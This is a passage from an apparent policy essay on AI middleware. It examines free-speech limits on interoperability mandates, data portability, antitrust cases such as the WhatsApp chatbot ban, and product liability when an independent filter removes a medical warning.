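Testing doesn't solve the problem of the waiver. Google would prefer to remove it and says phone makers already vet the assistants they build in. But without it, an assistant could get deep access only by passing Google's scheme or making a deal with a company such as Samsung. A hobbyist like the developer of the For You feed would probably do neither. The waiver keeps the phone open to such people, but it exposes others to fraud. A clear warning and a day's delay before it took effect would barely inconvenience the hobbyist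 and would disrupt many scams, which depend on hurrying the victim.

### Would a mandate violate free speech?

In the United States, a mandate would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. But a majority said that a platform is engaged in expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed like Facebook's, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views.

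A platform could use this reasoning against middleware. If the feed is Facebook's speech, then a law that lets outsiders reorder it interferes with that speech. A model provider could make the same argument about an assistant's answers. OpenAI, for example, could say that requiring it to host another company's rewriting layer inside ChatGPT would make it deliver somebody else's message.

Supporters can reply that Texas wanted to change what platforms showed everyone, whereas a middleware mandate would leave the platform's own feed in place for anyone who wants it. Users would choose the alternative, and the state would have no say in its content. Supporters also have a helpful precedent in the American law that requires cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1997 by five votes to four. The Court had already decided that the rule did not depend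 on what the stations said, so Congress had to meet a less demanding test.

Congress met the test in the cable case partly because it was protecting broadcasters from cable companies that could cut them off, rather than trying to improve what viewers heard. A mandate that Congress justifies by competition would have a better chance than one it justifies by the health of political debate. Fukuyama's group cared more about power over political speech than about competition, so a bill drafted to win in court might have to play down the reason its supporters wanted it.

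The risk also depends on what the law requires. Letting people export their data, or letting an agent change their account settings, has little to do with what the platform expresses. Opening an uncurated feed to competitors has more to do with it. Fukuyama and Goel's 2021 plan, in which the platform would display an outside company's labels on its own pages, is probably the riskiest, because courts are wary of laws that make someone carry another speaker's words. The risk would be much lower if the user's own software added the labels after the page arrived.

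It is unclear how far *Moody* extends to AI assistants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. If other courts also decline to treat chatbot output as speech, a mandate for assistants could be easier to defend than one for social media. But users would also have less protection from a government that wanted to control what assistants say about politics.

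### Taking your memory with you

Even a perfect right to connect would not help people who stay with an assistant because of the information it has stored about them. They would need to be able to take that information elsewhere.

Article 6(9) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to let users, or a company they authorise, take the data they have provided or generated on a designated service, free of charge and continuously. A person could use this to give a rival assistant access to years of Google searches. The Commission has designated Google services including Search, YouTube, Maps and Android, but not Gemini. The duty therefore doesn't cover data from conversations with Gemini, and it doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

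The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, applies to more companies. It entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given to a company of any size, which should include what they typed into a chatbot. But European regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about a person, so users could leave without the inferred parts of an assistant's memory, such as a note that someone prefers blunt answers or worries about money.

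This gap matters less than it would have a few years ago, because a new assistant can read the old transcripts and write its own notes. A live connection would still be better than a one-off copy, because it would let someone use two assistants at once and keep both up to date.

Companies are meanwhile writing voluntary standards. In December 2026, OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and NVIDIA published an open letter, Interoperable Context, which commits them to standards that let people reuse their information across AI tools. Their examples include a shared knowledge base, instructions and skills that work in any agent, and documents that one agent creates and another can use. An engineering team could try a new coding agent without explaining its codebase again.

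The letter leaves out conversation histories, memories and personalisation, the information that makes it hardest to switch assistants. Its signatories say that users and platforms "may reasonably expect" this information to stay private within one service. The headline of PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) therefore somewhat overstates the letter's scope.

One argument for the exclusion is privacy, because a long chat history contains other people's secrets as well as the user's, like the private posts of Keller's cousin. That is a good reason not to let histories flow automatically between companies, but a poor one for refusing users who ask for their own. OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant, also has more to lose from easy switching than almost any other company.

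Voluntary standards have advantages. The Model Context Protocol spread across the industry without any law, and the engineers who wrote it understood the products. If Google meets the deadline, most of the features in the Commission's Android case will reach phones about 18 months after the case opened, and only Europeans will have a right to them. But companies that write their own rules can leave out whatever they like, and nobody can make them stay. Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's four signatories in early December, although Anthropic created two of the standards the letter relies on.

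The two approaches can also work together. Warner's draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, look for existing open protocols that agents could use and write model standards only where none exist. Companies would still design most of the connections, but Congress would decide which ones they had to offer and could add conversation histories to the list.

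## Does competition law help or hinder independent layers?

Competition law, or antitrust, already covers every company, while an interoperability mandate binds only those that legislators or regulators single out. In the US, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies to win or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out. In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. If either law required Facebook or OpenAI to admit independent layers, those layers could gain access without Congress passing Warner's bills.

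### Middleware or antitrust?

Fukuyama preferred middleware to antitrust partly because of how American antitrust has developed. Since the 1970s, courts influenced by the legal scholar Robert Bork have judged companies mainly by their effect on consumers. Fukuyama told ProMarket that splitting Facebook and Google into 12 companies would solve the problem his group was addressing, but he thought it was not politically or legally feasible. Milder remedies, such as stopping a platform from buying start-ups, would leave it as the main place where people discuss politics.

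The "New Brandeisian" school of antitrust argues that Congress wrote the Sherman Act to limit political power as well as high prices. Fukuyama accepted that this reading might be right but feared what he called "gangster antitrust", in which officials bring cases to punish their enemies. He suspected the first Trump administration of this when it tried to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN.

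Fukuyama also hoped the platforms would fight middleware less than a break-up. Dick Costolo, a former chief executive of Twitter, had told the group that handing decisions about acceptable speech to somebody else would be a godsend. But that applies only to the lighter kind of middleware. In the same interview, Fukuyama agreed that platforms would resist "tooth and nail" the kind that takes over the whole feed.

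Supporters of antitrust can answer that their law already exists and needs no new agency or revenue-sharing scheme. It is also safer under the First Amendment, because an antitrust order can leave alone the feed-curation choices that *Moody* protects. In 1945 the Supreme Court rejected the Associated Press's claim that press freedom protected rules that helped member newspapers keep local competitors out of the news agency.

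The claim that antitrust is simpler looks weaker after the last few years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook (now Meta) in December 2020 and lost in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg found that the agency had not proved Meta still held a monopoly, since Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed. Fukuyama's warning about slow cases has held up well, although Congress hasn't passed a middleware law in that time either.

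### Singh's conditions

Madhavi Singh, who helps run an antitrust project at Yale, argues that middleware will not work unless the law also changes the structure of the industry. Platforms would have to give every provider the same access to their APIs and stop offering their own recommendation algorithms. Facebook, for example, would store posts while other companies ranked them.

The first condition responds to how Facebook has treated competitors. Singh writes that when Google launched a rival social network, Facebook barred apps that used its APIs from connecting to competing networks. After Twitter bought the video app Vine, Facebook changed its APIs so that Vine's users could no longer upload videos to Facebook.

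Singh thinks a rule of equal access would fail without the second condition. A platform that still had its own algorithm could keep finding small technical ways to favour it, and a regulator would have to check every change. Even if the platform didn't favour its own algorithm, users might stay with it out of habit. The low use of outside feeds on Bluesky supports this.

Separation would force users to choose a ranking provider, but it has serious drawbacks. Millions of people who are content with Facebook's ranking would lose it, and somebody would have to decide what to show those who never picked a replacement. Separation would also be the hardest kind of middleware law to defend in an American court because, if ranking is Facebook's expression, a ban on ranking forbids that expression entirely.

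Singh concedes that service might get worse at first, as it did when the government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s. After the breakup, patenting in the technologies where AT&T had been active grew by 19% a year relative to similar technologies. Much of the industry later consolidated again, and by 2020 more than 80 million Americans could get broadband from only one company. Singh thinks middleware might follow the same path, but that a period of competition would still be worth having. The patent study is decent evidence for that. The claim that Google would not have survived without the government's case against Microsoft is much harder to test.

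Separation doesn't apply neatly to AI assistants, because the same training produces both a model's opinions and its ability to answer. The nearest equivalent would be to bar OpenAI from running ChatGPT but let it sell its models to other companies. That would protect independent assistants but would not make the models more varied.

### Four legal theories

An independent company that wanted to use existing law would have four main theories to choose from.

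| Theory | What the company complains about | Test in the United States | Test in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to deal | A monopolist won't supply a rival or connect to it | The monopolist ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, giving up short-term profit in order to exclude the rival | Access is indispensable, refusal would eliminate competition, and the refusal has no good justification; the test is easier if the dominant company built its platform for outsiders |
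| Essential facilities | A monopolist controls something that rivals need | Rivals can't reasonably duplicate it, and the monopolist could share it but won't; the Supreme Court has never endorsed this theory | Largely the same as refusal to deal |
| Self-preferencing | A company favours its own product on its own platform | No separate rule, so the complaint has to fit another theory | The favouritism departs from normal competition and is capable of restricting it |
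| Tying | A company supplies one product only with another | There are two separate products, power over the first, pressure to take the second, and a substantial effect on trade; for software platforms, courts also weigh the benefits | There are two separate products, dominance in the first, no real choice about the second, and likely harm to competition |

American courts seldom order a company to deal with its rivals. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which a customer complained that Verizon gave competing phone companies poor access to its network. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, gave several reasons for caution. A company that has to share what it builds has less reason to build it. Judges would have to set prices and terms, which they do badly. And rivals who must negotiate with each other may collude.

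The main exception is a 1985 Supreme Court case about ski resorts. A company that owned three of the four mountains at Aspen had long sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company, but in *Trinko* it later described the case as at or near the limit of liability.

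*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) comes closer to middleware. Microsoft had shared some Windows interfaces with outside developers, including the makers of WordPerfect, a word processor, and then withdrew them. An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. It found that Novell, WordPerfect's former owner, had not shown that Microsoft gave up profits, because the move helped sell Microsoft's own word processor. On this reasoning, a company can often lawfully cut off an outside product to help its own. Boasberg similarly held in 2021 that Facebook's policy of withholding its APIs from competing apps was lawful.

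Singh therefore concludes that a statute is more practical than stretching antitrust law. A tying claim would also be difficult, because a platform can argue that its posts and its ranking have always been one product. Courts struggled to decide whether Windows and Internet Explorer were separate products, even though Microsoft had built them at different times.

European law changed in February 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders to use, an outsider need not prove that access is indispensable. It can be enough that access would make the outsider's product more attractive. The dominant company can still refuse if the connection would endanger security or is technically impossible, and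 it can ask for a fair payment. Italy's Council of State applied the ruling that October and confirmed that Google had broken the law, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

### Do the theories fit model providers?

The European rule looks promising for middleware because a model's API is a platform for outsiders. But the rule applies only to dominant companies, and most American theories require a monopolist. Whether any AI company qualifies depends on the measure. ChatGPT's share of assistant users is just short of the 50% at which EU law normally presumes dominance, and well short of what American courts usually require for a monopoly. Its share of sessions is much larger and would probably be enough for both. Neither figure measures the market in which middleware companies buy access to models, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete.

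A layer that can work with any capable model has several suppliers to choose from, so no single one is essential, but a layer built to correct ChatGPT's answers depends on ChatGPT. Judges define markets by what customers could use instead, so they would probably define the market to include competing models rather than ChatGPT alone.

Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf looks a little like the Aspen case, because Anthropic ended a working arrangement while continuing to sell to others. But Windsurf could buy other models, and Anthropic had a business reason not to supply a company that OpenAI was expected to own.

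Anthropic's lower price for users of its own coding tool raises a different issue, called a margin squeeze. This happens when a supplier charges rivals so much for an input, and its own customers so little for the finished product, that an equally efficient rival can't make money. In the EU, a margin squeeze can be an abuse if the supplier is dominant. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that it is not a separate offence when the supplier has no duty to deal with the rival.

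Tying claims may have more promise for an assistant's memory. Moure and colleagues suggest that if independent memory services fail to catch on, regulators might treat a company's requirement that people use its own service as illegal tying. Independent services that store a user's memory already exist, which helps to show that memory is a separate product. A provider would reply that remembering the last conversation is part of being a good assistant. Independent layers that keep a user's history and make it easy to switch assistants would gain most from this theory.

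### A neutrality rule for models

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, want a new rule rather than a better lawsuit. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a May 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, they argue that model providers have a conflict of interest because they sell models to start-ups and also compete with them.

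The article's evidence of dependence is mixed. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, had built their business around AI, and nearly all of these relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The article also puts payments for access to models at more than $37 billion in 2025, citing the investment firm Menlo Ventures. That seems too high, because Menlo's figure covers all business spending on generative AI, including finished applications. Relying on one of the three companies also does not show that a start-up would be unable to switch to another, and a cut-off would be dangerous only if it could not switch.

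Ramzanali and Wheeler's examples are stronger. Besides Windsurf, they point to the code editor Cursor. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor. Under SpaceX, Cursor would have a reason to steer people towards Grok. A middleware router could lose its independence in the same way.

Their remedy resembles the old duties of railways and telephone companies. It would bar model providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy their products. Congress or the states could pass such a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act already contains similar duties, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

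A rule like this would have protected Windsurf, and it would let a children's charity buy a model on the same terms as anybody else. Much would depend on the meaning of "unjust". Anthropic could argue that its own tool gets a better price because it uses the model more efficiently, and a regulator would need the company's cost data to judge that claim. The rule wouldn't change what the model refuses to do, as long as the provider applied the same refusals to everyone.

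### The case against stepping in

The main objection is that the market for models is already competitive. Moure and colleagues, who want more openness, say that OpenAI's models "don't seem so special anymore". Cursor grew from nothing to more than $100 million in annual revenue in 18 months by using several companies' models. If one provider mistreats a customer, another will usually want the business.

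Stanford's AI Index for 2025 also found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one) in about two years. Companies with a secure monopoly don't usually cut prices that much. But the newest models remain expensive, and low prices don't help a customer that a provider won't serve.

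Open-weight models give a middleware company a fallback that no model provider can switch off. This works well for a company that needs a capable model to check or rewrite text, but it is less useful to a company whose subscribers want to keep using ChatGPT.

Scalia also worried about investment. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a provider may spend less if it expects to share the rewards with competitors. This is a strong argument against free access but a weaker one against Ramzanali and Wheeler's rule, which would let providers charge any price as long as they charged everyone fairly. But providers have limited computing power, so a duty to treat outsiders equally could slow service for their own users.

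Competition in models may also matter less than competition in assistants, which get harder to leave as they store more about their users. Moure and colleagues expect companies to make leaving even harder by bundling assistants with other products, as Google does by building Gemini into its office software. Enforcement that waits until an assistant has an obvious monopoly may therefore come too late, even if the market for models looks competitive.

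### WhatsApp and the rival chatbots

The best current test of these ideas concerns which AI assistants can reach people through WhatsApp. Meta lets businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API, and companies such as OpenAI used it to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in March 2025. On 15 October 2025, it announced terms that banned other general-purpose assistants from the API, and the ban took effect on 15 January 2026.

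Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was tying Meta AI to WhatsApp, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) found that the terms might seriously and irreparably harm competition while the investigation continued. The Android Auto ruling made this easier. In *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, on Wolters Kluwer's competition blog, escadas argued that Meta had clearly built the API for other companies, so shutting out rivals probably broke the law by itself.

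The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta let the rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that competitors could not sustain a business at that price. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) describes this as only the second such emergency order under the current rules. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

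Italy has since closed its case. The Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy in April, so the Italian authority could no longer pursue the matter (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Meta*).

Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The point about OpenAI is fair, since it hardly needs a subsidy. But the order also covers small assistants such as Luzia and Poke, and it only restores terms that Meta itself had chosen. In the full decision, published in October 2026, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants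 published by EU Commission*.

The order is provisional, and the Commission has found only that Meta broke the law "at first sight", but it shows that European competition law can deal with the tactic that ruined Block Party and Apollo, a price so high that it works as a ban. Rivals were back, at least on paper, less than five months after Meta's ban took effect, while the FTC's case against Facebook took almost five years to reach a judgment.

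The WhatsApp case also shows how competition law could discourage openness. The Commission's case relies on Meta having already opened the API to outsiders. The Aspen ruling likewise went against a company that had once cooperated. A cautious lawyer might advise the next platform never to open an API, and an independent layer would then have a much weaker claim to access.

Competition law can hinder small middleware companies more directly. If a dozen of them agreed on a maximum price to pay OpenAI for access, they could violate price-fixing rules, even though each is much smaller than OpenAI. Singh's summary for ProMarket calls for laws that would let publishers and advertisers bargain collectively with platforms. Middleware companies may need the same protection.

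### What the Google search case means for AI

The American government has had more success against Google than against Meta. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, largely by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make it the default. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, and he let Google keep paying for placement. But he banned exclusive deals for both search and the Gemini app.

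Google can therefore pay Samsung to install Gemini on its phones but not to leave out ChatGPT. Mehta applied this limit to AI because he wanted to stop Google from repeating what it had done in search, although nobody had shown that it had a monopoly in AI. He also cited the rise of AI companies as a reason for restraint, since they were better placed to challenge Google than most search companies had been for decades.

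Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results. Those competitors can include AI companies, so an independent assistant could use Google's results to ground its answers. To qualify, a company must show that it plans to compete in search and can keep the data secure. A volunteer who wanted to label Gemini's answers would not qualify, and the judgment does not let outsiders change those answers. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

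### Choice of values, or only access for rivals?

Ribera said that the WhatsApp order preserves people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them", which is close to what middleware's supporters want. But the order protects a choice between companies, and it would achieve everything competition law requires even if ChatGPT, Luzia and Meta AI all gave the same answer about the minimum wage.

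Competition law counts variety and quality as benefits to consumers, but it mostly relies on competition to produce them. The shared outlook that Barmettler found among leading models suggests that competition may not produce political variety. A shared slant is not illegal if each company arrived at it independently.

Competition law protects a layer that offers different values mainly when the layer is also a business rival. Suppose a dominant provider cut off a trade union's assistant because the provider was launching a competing one. The union might have a case, at least in Europe. If the two didn't compete and the provider cut off the assistant because an executive disliked the union's politics, the union would have a much weaker case, though this is the kind of decision Fukuyama worried about.

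American antitrust law has sometimes had broader aims. In the Associated Press case, the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment rests on the assumption that the public benefits from "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources". The resulting order required the agency to stop its members from using their rules to keep competitors out. Each newspaper could still decide what to print, so readers got more diverse news only if the newcomers chose to write it.

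## Who is liable when an independent layer changes the answer?

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, hurts her back and asks a health assistant how much ibuprofen she can take. The assistant gives the usual dose, then warns that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people on blood thinners. She never sees the warning because an independent filter she installed cuts medical answers to two sentences. She takes ibuprofen for a week and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

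A two-person company made the filter, a browser extension that shortens text with a small language model. A larger company operates the assistant and rents the model behind it from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The filter's maker is the obvious one to sue, since the assistant gave a good answer. But the maker may have no money, so the woman's lawyer will also look for claims against the other two companies.

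### Whose words did she read?

In the United States, all three companies would consider a defence under Section 230(c)(1). It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger on Facebook had told the woman to take ibuprofen, she could sue the stranger but probably not Facebook. The defence fails if the service was itself responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. (Section 230(c)(2)(B), the clause Zuckerman relied on, would probably not help the filter's maker either, because it protects tools for blocking objectionable material and the woman had no objection to the warning.)

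An assistant writes its own answers, so the operator and the model provider probably can't use Section 230 as a defence. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to *Reason*. Companies have been slow to test this. When a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement, OpenAI won on ordinary defamation law without raising Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI saw no reason to risk a bad ruling.

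The filter's maker has a better argument, because somebody else's system wrote the answer and the filter only removed part of it. Editors can usually trim other people's posts without losing protection. But in 2008 the Ninth Circuit said that a website would lose its protection if it deleted the word "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork", because the deletion would create the libel. Deleting the only sentence that told this user the dose was unsafe looks much the same.

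Rewriting an answer is riskier still. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of an investment scam alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had produced some of the text and images in the scammers' Facebook ads. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the added language was "still the creation of Meta". The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the *Bouck* victims lost anyway. In June, Seeborg ruled that if Meta had helped to write the ads, the complaint was really about securities fraud, and federal law barred the victims from suing under state law.

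Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think *Bouck* was wrong about Section 230. They argue that a generative tool is as neutral as any other tool because it works the same way whether or not its user has an unlawful purpose. That argument helps Meta more than it helps the filter's maker, because a scammer supplied the unlawful purpose in *Bouck*, whereas the filter removed the warning by working as its maker had designed it.

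Using AI to moderate content seems legally safer than using it to write content. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a court held that a site kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. Courts disagree about ranking algorithms, as Quinn Emanuel notes, though a New York appeals court protected them in 2025. A layer therefore has a reasonable defence when it hides or reorders other people's posts, but a poor one when it rewrites an assistant's answer. This is a problem for middleware on assistants, because rewriting is the most useful thing it can do there.

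### Is the filter a product?

The woman can bring two main kinds of claim. For negligence, she must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. For strict product liability, she needs to show only that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, even if its maker was careful.

Strict liability normally applies to products, not ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on the book. An AI assistant's operator could argue that the assistant's answers resemble the encyclopedia, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

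The Florida judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, took a different approach. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the judge let the product liability claim go ahead even though the company argued that its app was software and therefore not a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the app counts as a product only where the defect lies in its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling.

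The filter fits this rule better than a chatbot does, because the woman objects to the filter's design rather than to any idea it expressed. The filter keeps two sentences regardless of what the others contain, and the maker could easily have designed it to keep every warning.

Several plaintiffs are already suing OpenAI over medical answers. In one suit, reported by the Daily Journal, the family of a man named Nelson alleges that ChatGPT suggested Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal drug, without warning that the combination could kill him. He died after taking both with alcohol. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another family blames ChatGPT for a schedule their daughter followed to come off her epilepsy medicine. Eight state attorneys general also included dangerous medical advice among the harms they described when they sued OpenAI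 on 14 October 2026. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. A company that advertised its filter as giving "everything you need to know in two sentences" could face the same charge.

### Dividing the blame

In the ibuprofen case, the operator's records would show that the assistant gave the warning, whereas the family in the Nelson case says ChatGPT never did. Those records would give the operator and the model provider a strong defence. American courts also rarely hold the maker of a sound component liable for a defect in someone else's product.

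The woman's best argument against the operator is that it knew about the problem. According to the Daily Journal, Seeborg observed in another suit against OpenAI in April 2026 that claims over missing warnings depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about. If the operator had recommended the filter to its customers and then ignored complaints about missing warnings, a jury might well find it negligent.

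Sometimes nobody will have made an obvious mistake. For example, an update might move a model's warnings from the start of its answers, where the filter kept them, to the end, where the filter cuts them. The provider's answers would be as accurate as before, and the filter's maker would have changed nothing. Kostakis Bouzoukas, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, warns that a product built on another company's model can change without any new code, and that each firm may hold only some of the facts that explain the change. Bouzoukas wants companies to get advance notice of updates, access to logs and a way to roll back. A large customer might negotiate that, but a two-person company whose software only reads a web page has no contract with the provider.

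Even a small share of the blame can be expensive. Suppose the woman has lost $400,000 in medical bills and wages, and a California jury adds $600,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 70% of the fault to the filter's maker, 20% to the operator and 10% to the woman, who ignored advice on the filter's website to consult a pharmacist. Her own fault reduces her claim to $900,000. In California, each negligent defendant is liable for all of the remaining economic loss, but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. If the filter's maker is bankrupt, the operator owes $360,000 for the economic loss and $120,000 for pain and suffering. That is $480,000, more than half of the damages, and the woman never receives the other $420,000.

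An operator that expects such bills has a respectable reason to keep independent filters out, on top of the commercial reasons it already had. The risk to each company depends on what exactly happened:

| Situation | Filter's maker | Assistant's operator | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user installs the filter and it deletes the warning | High | Low, unless it knew of the problem and promoted the filter | Low |
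| The operator builds the filter into its own app | High | High | Low |
| The assistant never gave a warning | Low | High | High |
| A model update moves the warning and the filter then cuts it | High, if it should have tested for this | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Legislators have mostly tried to make it easier to sue AI companies. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill (Fortune, 2025). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and could make a business that substantially modifies one liable as its developer. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The filter's maker therefore couldn't blame its language model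 for choosing which sentences to drop. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

### The new European rules

In the EU, the woman could use the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while older ones stay under a 1985 directive that did not mention software. A directive works through national law, so if a country is late in passing that law, an injured person there generally can't use the directive against a private company.

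The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists. A free filter that makes money by exploiting users' personal data would probably not qualify for the exemption.

Information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a severe reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An operator might argue that an assistant's wrong answer is like the horseradish column. The woman could reply that the filter is software and that it malfunctioned, which is a stronger position, though courts have yet to settle the line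 between wrong information and malfunctioning software.

Several companies can be liable for the same injury under the directive, and the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Whether the operator is among them depends largely on control. If the operator built the filter into its app, the filter would be a component, and the operator would be liable for its defects alongside the maker. A company does not become liable merely by making a connection technically possible or by failing to forbid it. This helps middleware, because an operator can leave an API open without becoming liable for everything that people attach to it.

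The directive also addresses the problem of split evidence. Once the woman presents a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if a company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. As long as the filter's maker can still update its software, it can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after release, for example because a model changed.

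A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim damages from that company, but the injured person can still sue the small company directly.

The EU's AI Act regulates companies in advance instead of compensating victims. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device needing outside assessment. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions can fall into this group, depending on its maker's intended purpose. A general text shortener probably would not qualify, but one sold for checking doses might.

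Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. It then takes over duties such as risk management, testing and record-keeping. The original provider has to share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. Most original providers could do that with one sentence in their terms, and the new provider would then have to meet its duties without that information.

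Changing a model brings separate duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A trade union that lightly retrained an open-weight model would use far less than that. The ibuprofen filter does not alter the assistant's model.

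The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical products. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. Once they do apply, claimants like the woman will be able to rely on a breach in court, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a product defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury. The Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

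European courts may also be unsympathetic to companies that tell users to check for themselves. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that an AI-written Google search summary was Google's own statement. Connor reports for DW that the judges rejected the defence that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal. The case concerned false claims rather than an injury, but a court might respond similarly if the filter's maker argued that users could press a "show full answer" button.

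### A filter that reads everything

The filter has to read medical answers to shorten them, and it usually has to read the questions too. Hogg and colleagues expect that nearly all commercially viable middleware will have to comply with the EU's GDPR, California's privacy law or both. The California law mainly covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or with data on at least 100,000 Californians, so it often won't apply to small companies, but the GDPR has no such threshold.

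If the filter sends conversations to its maker's servers, the maker becomes responsible for them under the GDPR. It must collect no more than it needs, explain what it does with the data and keep them secure. Health data need a further justification, normally the person's explicit consent. If the maker passes the text to a model provider, it needs a contract limiting what the provider may do with it. The maker has to report serious breaches to the regulator within 72 hours, and people can claim compensation if a violation harms them.

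A user's consent doesn't cover the other people she mentions. If the woman asks about her mother's heart pills, she also discloses information about her mother's health, and she can't consent on her mother's behalf, just as Keller couldn't for her cousin. The legal exemption for private life allows a household to use an assistant this way, but it doesn't cover the company that processes the text.

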